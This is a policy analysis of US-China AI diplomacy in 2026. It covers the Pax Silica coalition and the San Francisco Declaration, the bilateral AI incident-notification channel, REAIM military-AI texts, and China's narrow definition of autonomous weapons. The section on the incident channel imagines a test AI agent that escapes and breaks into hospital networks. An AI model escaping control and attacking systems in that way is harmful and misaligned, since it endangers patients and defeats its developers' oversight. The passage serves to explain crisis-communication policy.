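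### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Washington's other main measure is to organise its partners. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, explained why in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. He said the United States must win races for innovation, market share and secure supply chains, and that opponents were turning supply chains into weapons and using dependency "as a leash". China's rare-earth controls are an obvious example.

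By June 2026 Pax Silica had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. At its launch, LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies* reported the State Department's statement that it is "not about isolating others". The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes the aim as a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China. The two descriptions are partly compatible, since a government can reduce its dependence on Chinese suppliers and still trade with China. But partners that agree to keep certain technologies out of Chinese hands are going beyond diversifying their suppliers.

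The San Francisco Declaration, which the State Department announced on 15 November 2026, moves in that direction. Its signers are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They call for coordinated action against economic coercion and "non-market policies and practices", a phrase that Western governments often use for Chinese state subsidies. VOA reported that they also promised joint action against anyone whose theft or smuggling of AI technology could seriously endanger national security. The declaration counts materials, software and knowledge, as well as finished goods, as sensitive technology. It also covers protecting the ports, energy and computer networks that AI supply chains rely on.

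Theft of AI technology can mean stealing a model's trained parameters, smuggling chips, or copying some of a model's abilities by sending it many questions and training a new model on the answers. This last method, called distillation, requires no break-in, and many engineers use it legitimately on their own models. Disputes arise when the model belongs to a competitor whose terms of service forbid it. The developer sees this as taking years of its expensive work, while the copier can argue that it paid for the answers and that nobody owns them.

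Copying a model by training another on its answers, known as distillation, could affect safety cooperation more directly than the chip dispute does. Outside evaluators need extensive access to a model and sometimes ask it thousands of questions. An American company that fears distillation may be unwilling to give a Chinese institute that access. A Chinese company could have the same objection to American evaluators, especially as its models improve. Limiting how many answers an evaluator may keep would help, but it would also make some findings harder for others to check.

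Pax Silica, the American grouping that leaves China out, is a poor example of safety rules being used to contain China. Nearly three dozen countries signed its June 2026 declaration on AI, which favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Beijing can fairly complain of exclusion from chips and supply chains, but that complaint does not apply to the Nordic or French safety texts, which the United States has not signed either.

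Two signers of the San Francisco Declaration have plans for AI safety. Britain wants to negotiate its Manchester Compact through the G20 in 2027, and Japan intends to hold an AI summit. A Chinese official might well ask whether governments that had just promised to coordinate on securing sensitive technology would use safety inspections to learn about Chinese models. There is no evidence that either government intends this.

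### What Chinese officials have objected to

Chinese ministries have publicly objected to the American measures. The commerce ministry said on 17 November that it was strongly dissatisfied with the new chip rule and would take countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. The rule took effect two days later. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, commenting on the San Francisco Declaration, objected to drawing ideological lines and forming closed groupings.

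State media made the charge of containment more bluntly. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, a Science and Technology Daily commentary of 25 November, accuses the signers of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security. It calls the declaration a shackle on development and says that excluding China will raise costs and lose American companies customers. The commentary has less authority than a ministry statement, but the two are consistent.

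All these statements concern chips and supply chains, and none describes the Call for Control, the Paris Call or any other safety text as a means of containment. The distinction is easy to miss because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Distrust over chips could plausibly spread to AI safety, but so far this is only an inference by outsiders, while Beijing's resentment of the controls is on the record.

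Xi came closest to linking export controls with AI cooperation during talks with Trump in Washington in September. He said China and the United States should make use of their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). He also proposed working together against misuse and keeping AI under human control. His first remark could be a mild criticism of the export controls, but in the public account he did not make their removal a condition for cooperation.

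### From Geneva to Shenzhen

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, during Biden's presidency. Both governments published accounts afterwards. The meeting produced no major agreement and was mostly about "setting up the table", in the words of Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. More than two years passed without another round. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who argues for practical cooperation alongside competition, calls this remarkable given how fast AI was developing (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

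Chip controls may have contributed to the gap, but so may other events in 2025. Donald Trump, who disliked talk of AI guardrails, became US president in January, and the two governments spent much of the year in a trade dispute that went well beyond AI.

Contact resumed when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. These were the Trump administration's first AI talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters. Xi made a state visit to Washington within days, and he and Trump met again in Shenzhen in November. The two sides' accounts of these meetings differ.

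| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Fact sheet does not mention AI | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| New York, 20 September | US proposed that each side notify the other of serious AI incidents | Exchanges on issues relating to AI; proposal not mentioned |
| Washington, 23–25 September | "Super Intelligence" dialogue, next exchange by November; channel for "SI incidents" | AI dialogue, next exchange in November; channel for AI incidents |
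| Shenzhen, 19 November | Trump: the leaders agreed to create joint safety mechanisms | More coordination on AI safety risks; AI to stay under human control; chips not mentioned |

China, not the White House, publicised the AI talks in May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, beef, poultry and soybeans but does not mention AI. Two days after its release, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). That agreement led to the September talks. The American omission may only mean that Trump preferred to advertise sales.

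In New York, Bessent told reporters about his proposal for an AI incident alert system and said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the idea. Li called the talks "not bad". She also reported that, according to Nikkei, the Americans planned to ask laboratories on both sides to share information about threats, which goes well beyond notifying governments after an incident.

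Trade officials led both delegations, so the same people handled AI safety and trade, but Greer said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded from the talks. According to Stanciuc, reopening those controls had been Beijing's most consistent goal. China still agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel within a week.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese accounts of the Washington talks. The two are nearly identical, which suggests that negotiators had settled the wording in advance, but they use different names for the technology, and the Americans wrote "by November" where the Chinese wrote "in November". The White House also claimed that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*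 (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Beijing confirmed only that it respected the American wording.

The agreement on AI was part of an eight-point consensus that also included tariff cuts on $30 billion of trade. The two governments separately promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

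In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices in Shenzhen for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should have no illusions about their differences. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed to create joint safety mechanisms, but he did not describe any. It is unclear whether the leaders' meeting counted as the promised November exchange, or whether officials held a separate session or still had to hold one.

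### How an incident channel would work

The most concrete result of the talks is the notification channel, which is meant to prevent an accident from becoming a security crisis. For example, an AI agent being tested at a Chinese company might escape and start breaking into American hospital networks. American investigators who traced the intrusions to servers in China could easily conclude that the Chinese state was attacking. If a Chinese official immediately reported that a test had gone wrong and explained how to recognise the agent's activity, the hospitals could block it and the US government would have less reason to retaliate. The United States could use the channel in the same way after an American accident.

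For this to work, the governments need to agree on which incidents to report. They announced the channel without publishing a threshold, and Berkowitz pointed out that nobody knew what each notification would contain. A low threshold would produce a stream of minor reports that officials soon ignore, but if only disasters count, a warning may come too late to be useful. The governments also need staff who can take a message at any hour, understand it and reach someone with the authority to act. The channel was still not operational in November, according to Reuters sources cited by VOA. Contact ran largely through senior officials, so it depended on their being available, in office and willing to talk to each other.

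Another difficulty is that a government can pass on only what it knows. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that no US federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The voluntary accord American companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines. The main US testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. If an American laboratory kept quiet about an escaped agent, Washington might have nothing to send, even if it sincerely wanted to use the channel. Delo thinks China's government has more power over its companies but has spread responsibility across several agencies.

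Export controls could discourage Chinese companies from reporting incidents. A useful report on a runaway agent would probably include where the agent was running and on what hardware. If the hardware included restricted American chips, the report could become evidence in an enforcement case, so the company would have good reason to leave out details or not report at all. The governments could reduce the problem by keeping hardware out of the standard report or by promising not to use reports for export enforcement. No such promise is public, and American enforcement officials might not want to give one.

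Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both governments see some value in them. But Beijing can still withhold such talks over an unrelated dispute. It cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, even though safety at sea was still as important as before.

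Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up. Similarly, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times after Shenzhen that frequent summits become valuable when they reduce the need for presidents to step into every dispute. At present the AI talks depend heavily on the two presidents, who say they get on well.

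### Whether the controls prevent cooperation

The events of 2026 suggest that chip controls do not make safety cooperation impossible. China agreed to an AI dialogue in May, a month after members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act. It agreed to the incident channel in September, although the Americans had refused to discuss chips. In November its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new rule. Two days later, in its official account of the Shenzhen meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety and did not mention the rule. Xi said that the two countries should manage differences they could not yet resolve and prevent escalation.

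The US chip controls can't by themselves explain why China signed some multilateral texts and stayed out of others. They were already in force when it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, the Paris statement in 2025 and the New Delhi Declaration in 2026, though they became stricter over that period.

Experts from both countries also separated trade disputes from AI risk. In the consensus document from an October 2025 dialogue on the digital economy (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026), they treated tariffs, rare earths and the US export blacklist as matters for negotiation, and separately recognised that AI poses systemic risks that no country can deal with alone. They were not speaking for their governments, so this shows only that people close to the subject considered the separation reasonable.

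The controls may still matter, for two reasons. First, both governments held back during 2026, and Washington delayed its toughest chip limits. The talks may have advanced because of that restraint. If so, a year of unrestrained controls could have had a different result. Trump's comment about not insulting China suggests that he saw some connection. Second, the commitments were easy ones. Neither side has agreed to delay a model, admit an inspector or hand over test results, and mistrust should matter most for these steps. A promise to talk doesn't show how China would respond to a request for access to its laboratories.

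The controls therefore probably limit how far cooperation goes rather than prevent it from starting. The next few months may test this inference. The trade truce ends on 10 January 2027 unless the governments extend it again, and a new US Congress convenes that month with Democrats in control of both chambers. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that he expects relations to become more tit-for-tat, with China falling back on restricting rare-earth exports. If Beijing answers a new chip rule with rare-earth controls and leaves the AI channel alone, chip controls and AI talks are separate issues. If it suspends the channel, as it cancelled the maritime talks in 2022, the case for a link will be much stronger.

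### Two-party deals and wider commitments

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could make multilateral commitments easier. The two governments would have to define a serious incident, decide what a report should contain and learn how each tests its models. The Paris Call asks for common severity levels and alert systems, and a scale that both AI powers already used would be an obvious starting point. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the notification mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow".

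A private channel between China and the United States could also take the place of wider commitments. If China can use it to manage its most dangerous AI risk, a misunderstanding with the United States, it has less reason to accept outside evaluators in exchange for anything the Paris Call offers. Washington prefers to work with partners it chooses rather than through global bodies, so a two-party arrangement suits it too. Other governments would learn of an incident only if China or the United States told them.

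A closed channel is also a little awkward for China because it objects to exclusive groupings, and it repeated that objection in the same month that the two leaders discussed joint safety mechanisms. China could answer that a hotline between two governments makes no rules for anyone else. That answer is fair for incident reports, but it would be less convincing if the two governments agreed on testing standards and then presented them to other countries as settled.

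Limited evidence suggests that China and the United States can pursue bilateral and multilateral agreements at the same time. Shortly before the September talks, both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a meeting of G20 innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, met China's science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, on the sidelines. The two countries could therefore sign a G20 text without first settling their bilateral agenda. But signing general principles for emerging technologies is quite different from agreeing to tests of frontier models.

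The G20 leaders are due to meet near Miami on 14–15 December 2026, and Trump is expected to meet Xi one-on-one there, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Says He Doesn't Expect Putin To Attend Florida G20 Summit* (2026). *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said the United States had cut back the summit's formal agenda and saw it largely as a setting for that meeting. If the two leaders privately agree on details of the incident channel while the G20 communiqué leaves out AI safety, other governments will have some reason to think that bilateral talks are displacing the talks that include them. A joint proposal to open the channel to other G20 members would suggest the opposite.

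## Military AI and autonomous weapons

Governments discuss military AI separately from civilian AI, mostly at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits and in UN disarmament bodies. China signed the first REAIM text, in 2023, but not the next two. It supports a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, but defines the weapons to be banned so narrowly that few would qualify. A lack of invitations explains less of China's non-participation here than it does for the civilian summits, because China was included in the most important military meetings.

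### The REAIM texts of 2023, 2024 and 2026

The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023. The summit's Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) invited governments, companies and universities to support a list of fairly general statements, and did not require governments to test weapons or report accidents. The signers acknowledged that they could not fully foresee the effects of military AI and said they would work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions. They also encouraged governments to write national strategies and share good practice.

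China endorsed the 2023 Call. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 states behind it, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Some later reporting is misleading. For example, a February 2026 Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, conflates the first two summits and gives the impression that China stayed out of both. But Lee, Reuters' correspondent at the second summit, reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that China had endorsed the 2023 text, and the German broadcaster DW reported the same.

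The second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more specific Blueprint for Action, published in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024). Endorsing governments committed to further talks on measures such as rigorous testing protocols, national oversight and continuous monitoring. They said people should stay appropriately involved in the use of force and be able to understand and trace an AI system's outputs. They also wanted to keep AI from helping states or terrorist groups acquire weapons of mass destruction, and called for human control over actions connected with the use of nuclear weapons.

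*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, puts the number of endorsing countries at 63. China, India and Israel took part in the summit but did not sign. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

The third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, went further into everyday military practice. In the document that REAIM published there, governments are to do the following, among other things:

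- review the legality of weapons that use AI, and test each system for the particular use the armed forces have in mind;
- keep records that investigators can follow after an accident, with a mechanism for reporting incidents;
- consider naming one official to coordinate responsible use across departments;
- share information on national policies and legal reviews, explore visits to facilities, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

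Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed the declaration on the day, and both China and the United States opted out. *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) later listed 45 endorsers, still without either country. The endorsers include non-Western countries such as Kenya, Senegal and nuclear-armed Pakistan, all founders of WAICO, the AI organisation that China promotes.

| Text | Endorsing states | China | United States | Russia | Nuclear weapons |
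|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | 57 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Not mentioned |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | 63 | Took part, did not sign | Signed | Not invited | Human control |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 on the day, 45 later | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not mentioned |

### Why China may have stopped signing

A Chinese representative attended the Seoul summit, but China did not endorse the resulting text, so something about the text, its sponsors or the timing must have deterred Beijing. Lee's report from the summit does not include China's reason. The Seoul case is clearer evidence that China chose not to join than its absence from any of the civilian texts, because for most of those, nobody outside the governments involved can tell whether China was invited.

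The clause on nuclear weapons, which was new in 2024, may be one reason China did not sign that year's text. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) noted that, according to the White House, China had already refused to promise that only humans would decide on nuclear use. The clause was probably not the only reason, because China also did not sign the A Coruña text, which has no nuclear clause, though China may have had a new objection in 2026.

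The level of detail in each text better fits China's decisions at all three summits. China endorsed the general text but not the two more concrete ones. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the A Coruña process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Her colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli had warned in Seoul that "by going too fast, too soon" the organisers risked losing many countries. Neither was speaking about China in particular. About 30 governments represented in Seoul did not endorse the text there, nor did 50 in A Coruña, and they are unlikely to have all had the same motive.

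The Seoul text addresses several of China's usual demands. It calls for open and inclusive discussion, help for developing countries, and security measures that do not undermine fair access to civilian AI. China may have been more concerned about a paragraph that acknowledges the US Political Declaration on military AI as one of several initiatives that should complement each other. Signing would have given the US declaration a little recognition, though this explanation is speculative.

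The United States also declined to sign in A Coruña, although it had signed both earlier texts. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant. A government may therefore refuse a REAIM text for reasons that have little to do with AI, and that could be true of China as well.

### The US Political Declaration

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding set of ten principles, at the Hague summit in February 2023. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, reproduces some of them. Under these principles, armed forces should use AI within a responsible human chain of command, weigh risks against benefits, and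 minimize unintended bias and accidents.

Few governments endorsed the first version of the U.S. declaration. Palayer and Bruun report that some objected to a provision on AI in nuclear command and control because they thought it treated nuclear weapons as legitimate. The United States dropped the provision and issued a revised declaration in November 2023. Fifty-eight states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The early endorsers listed by the U.S. State Department (2023) included many European allies, as well as Japan, Singapore, Libya and Malawi. China is not known to have joined.

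The endorsing states met in Washington in March 2024 and set up working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. The assurance group deals with testing, protection against errors, and ways for a person to override a system. Palayer and Bruun describe the declaration as an attempt to bring like-minded states together under shared principles. If China joined now, it would have to accept American wording and enter groups that American officials helped set up. That would be awkward for a government that objects to selective groupings.

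Nuclear wording like that of the dropped provision can also draw objections from opposing sides. A nuclear-armed state may dislike any limit on how it runs its weapons, while a state that wants to abolish them may refuse a text that only asks their owners to be careful. The Seoul text included a statement, meant to satisfy the second group, that its clause did not prejudice the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

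### Votes at the United Nations

Later in 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea brought the main ideas from Seoul to the UN General Assembly in a resolution on military AI and its implications for peace and security, but left out the reference to weapons of mass destruction. The resolution invites states to continue their discussions and asks the secretary-general to collect their views. According to Palayer and Bruun, 159 countries voted for it. Russia and North Korea voted against, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

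China neither voted against the resolution nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. A vote in favour seems much more likely, given China's interest in the subject. China did not join Russia, which complained among other things that the resolution reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states. Beijing makes similar complaints about other AI texts, so one might have expected it to do so here. It apparently tolerated ideas from Seoul once they came through the UN, without the nuclear wording or new duties for its armed forces.

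In 2024, Austria sponsored a UN resolution specifically on autonomous weapons that added consultations in New York to the existing talks in Geneva. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, that called for negotiating an instrument on these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross cited it a month later, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Neither Anews nor Palayer and Bruun report how China voted on these resolutions. Readers can check those votes, and China's vote on AI in nuclear command, in the UN's voting records. A vote for a resolution would show that a country supports its general direction, but not which weapons the country is willing to give up.

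### The expert group in Geneva

The detailed work on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 member states, including China, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, and since 2017 mainly in a group of governmental experts. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a result.

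After more than a decade of talks, states have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. In 2024 most states accepted the usual description, a weapon that selects and attacks its own targets once activated. Others disagreed about the human role, which systems to include, and whether a weapon has to be lethal. Russia and Türkiye wanted to agree on a definition before discussing rules.

Support has grown for a two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In 2024 nearly all members accepted that a weapon whose behaviour nobody can reasonably anticipate or control is already unlawful, with Russia the most notable exception. They disagreed over further limits. New Zealand, Pakistan and Palestine wanted to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and allow them to target only objects. Germany, Israel and Britain replied that legality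 depends on the circumstances. The United States resisted a ban on weapons whose actions nobody can explain or trace afterwards. The group's disputes therefore go well beyond differences between China and the West.

At the convention's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The article does not name China among the opponents.

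The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the convention but doesn't have to be. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Because the members decide by consensus, China must at least have been willing to let the compromise pass, but this is weak evidence of enthusiasm, since the same is true of the United States and Russia.

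China wants work on autonomous weapons to stay within the convention. In a working paper for the members' meeting in November 2025, China (2025) said that the convention plays "an irreplaceable role" and provides a crucial platform for options on these weapons. This preference is slightly at odds with China's argument that every country should share in making the rules for AI, because the General Assembly has 65 more members than the convention. The General Assembly's debates can also include human rights and ethics as well as the law of war. But a weapons treaty is of little use without the states that have the weapons, and the convention includes the main military powers. It also gives each of them a veto, which none of them has in the General Assembly. China may prefer the convention because the main military powers belong to it, because it gives China a veto, or for both reasons.

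### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

China has endorsed a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons for years, which appears to put it closer to Austria than to the United States. The difficulty is which weapons the instrument would cover. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an essay, reports that in 2018 China proposed five features that a weapon must all have to count as a lethal autonomous weapon, and calls this definition "somewhat narrow".

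In 2022 China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Its description of unacceptable weapons again started with lethality and the absence of human control, and allowed states to add further characteristics.

The 2018 proposal called the five features essential, which implies that the ban applies only to weapons that have all of them. Applying it to weapons with any one feature makes little sense, because it would then ban rifles for being lethal. If all five are required, adding more characteristics to the list would make the ban even narrower.

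Loitering munitions illustrate the effect. These are drones that carry an explosive, circle over an area and dive onto a target when they find one. The table compares an ordinary landmine, which contains no AI, with a hypothetical loitering munition that recognises enemy radars by itself, runs software that stays fixed during the flight, and lets an operator call off the attack until the last moment.

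| Feature in China's definition | Meaning | Loitering munition with recall | Ordinary landmine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Carries enough explosive or other payload to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | No, the operator can step in | Yes, once a soldier has laid it |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it after activation | No | Yes, for simple types |
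| Indiscriminate effects | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets | No, it looks for radars | Yes |
| Evolution | Learns on its own by interacting with its surroundings | No | No |

The loitering munition has only one of the five features, so China's ban would not cover it. Removing the operator's radio link would add two more, autonomy and impossibility of termination. The munition would then hunt and attack without anyone being able to stop it, but it would still fall outside the ban because it attacks only radars and does not learn. Landmines have four of the five features, but they would also fall outside the ban because they do not learn, although other treaty rules deal with them.

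A manufacturer could also easily get around the third feature by giving any drone a recall command and saying that termination is possible. In battle, the enemy would probably jam the signal and block the recall. To close this gap, negotiators would have to specify how reliably the command must work and under what conditions.

Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features. It would attack whoever was in front of it, change its behaviour in ways its owners had not planned, and keep attacking after an order to stop, so it would endanger the troops who launched it. It would already be unlawful, since the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks and the expert group agrees that this law applies in full to autonomous weapons. A ban limited to such weapons would therefore add little to existing law, and China could accept one without giving up anything it is likely to want.

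The description most states prefer would cover the loitering munition whenever it chooses which radar to attack. Under the two-tier approach, governments could still permit it with conditions, such as a limit on how long it may circle or how far it may fly.

Some Western proposals for a ban are narrow too. Seven European countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, suggested outlawing lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", according to *CCW Report*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will that follows the talks. A drone that an operator can recall would fall outside this ban as well. According to the report, China's two classes differ from the European ones in their approach. One clear difference in the published features is that a weapon would not have to learn or strike indiscriminately to fall under the European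 ban. The ban could therefore cover the radar-hunting drone without a link, if no human were responsible for its use either.

### Reasons for the narrow definition

When China proposed the two classes, it said the aim was to keep weapons reliable, manageable and within the law of war. It also defended states' rights to use the relevant technologies peacefully. This second concern has some basis, because the software a drone uses to recognise a radar is closely related to the software another uses to inspect power lines, and a loosely worded ban could give governments a reason to restrict trade in both. China already faces American controls on chips, so it has reason to be wary of new grounds for export restrictions.

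A defender of the definition could add that a small ban is better than none. The expert group works by consensus and has failed for years to agree on much broader language. Starting with weapons nobody wants might at least establish a binding rule that members could later extend. If states also imposed strict conditions on the second class, "acceptable" weapons, such as a working recall command and tests in realistic conditions, the arrangement could accomplish a good deal even if almost no weapons were banned.

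Critics may infer that China chose its definition so that it could speak in favour of a treaty while its armed forces go on developing nearly any autonomous weapon they like. The definition would certainly have that effect, but no Chinese official has said that Beijing chose it for that reason. The next two years in Geneva should provide better evidence, because the expert group has to draft an instrument and China will have to say what it would require of the weapons it considers acceptable. If China supports only general phrases about compliance with the law, the critics' reading will look stronger.

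### What the leaders have agreed

In private talks, the Chinese and American leaders have twice gone further than China was willing to go in the recent REAIM texts. At the APEC summit in Lima in November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, according to RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore. About two months earlier, China had declined to sign the Seoul text, which included a clause on nuclear weapons.

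China may have changed its mind, or preferred to make the promise to an American president rather than a conference. The wording may also have mattered. The Seoul clause asks for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, while the Lima understanding covers only the decision itself. If an AI system reads satellite images and warns of incoming missiles, and a commander orders a launch in response, the Lima understanding has been kept because a human made the decision. The Seoul wording would also have required human control over the warning. A military that uses AI for early warning, or plans to, could therefore accept the Lima wording much more easily.

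The second understanding comes from Xi's meeting with President Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He listed the agreement among the trip's major achievements.

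Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These are quite different rules. Many navies let a ship's defence system shoot down incoming missiles automatically because there are only seconds to react. The first version would forbid that, while the other two would probably allow it. Those two also seem to allow a human commander to launch an operation and then let the drones choose every target.

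Only the American side has described the Shenzhen understanding in this detail. After the meeting, China publicly called for AI to remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm a rule for the armed forces. Neither government has published a text showing which version they meant. Bessent is a treasury secretary, and it is unclear whether defence officials on either side have started turning the understanding into orders.

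Even so, the two understandings suggest that on military AI, China will accept a principle about human control, at least when the United States accepts the same one. But both understandings are bilateral, so they don't include other countries with autonomous or nuclear weapons.

### Secrecy and the fear of falling behind

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while adversaries go ahead. Suppose two rival forces each require an officer to approve every shot by a drone. A force that drops the requirement gains an advantage because its drones react faster, and a force that keeps it after its rival has dropped it loses battles. Each side therefore does better by dropping the requirement whatever the other does, although both might prefer that neither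 did. A non-binding declaration does little to change this, especially since an observer cannot tell from the outside of a drone whether an officer must approve its shots.

Brekelmans himself showed this pressure when he said that Russia and China were moving very fast, so it was urgent both to develop military AI and to keep working on its responsible use. A Chinese general could say much the same about the United States. The fear of falling behind also appears in the 2023 text that China signed, which warns that failure to adopt AI in time "may result in a military disadvantage" and that adopting it too early may cause inadvertent harm. The Seoul signers likewise stressed that work on responsible use does not hamper research and development.

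The fear of falling behind is a poor reason to refuse most of the A Coruña text. Training operators, testing systems under realistic conditions and keeping records after accidents make weapons more reliable for the force that owns them. An army that skipped these steps might field a drone a few months earlier, but the drone might then attack that army's own vehicles. The fear much better explains resistance to slowing decisions or giving up a whole type of weapon.

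Military secrecy makes states reluctant to share information. If a country described in detail how it tests a drone's target recognition, an adversary could work out which kinds of camouflage the drone had not been tested against. Incident reports would reveal more, because each one describes a failure. Visits to military facilities carry similar risks. These concerns apply to the United States, Russia, India and Israel as much as to China, and none of them has endorsed every REAIM text.

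The A Coruña text allows for concerns about secrecy by making its provisions easy to escape. Countries are to share information "where consistent with national security" and to explore visits only where feasible, so a government could sign and then share almost nothing. Secrecy is therefore also a weaker explanation for China's refusal to sign this text than it first appears, unless China expects the next text to leave out these exceptions. That would be reasonable to expect, since the demands became steadily more concrete over three summits.

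## How compliance could be checked, and why it is hard

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, argued in September 2026 that it would be impossible to check whether China honoured any AI commitment. He said "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judged that governments could already check an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project. They could not yet check rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious work. The paper found the weakest prospects for checking detailed rules on AI weapons, which move around and which armed forces keep secret.

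### What would count as evidence

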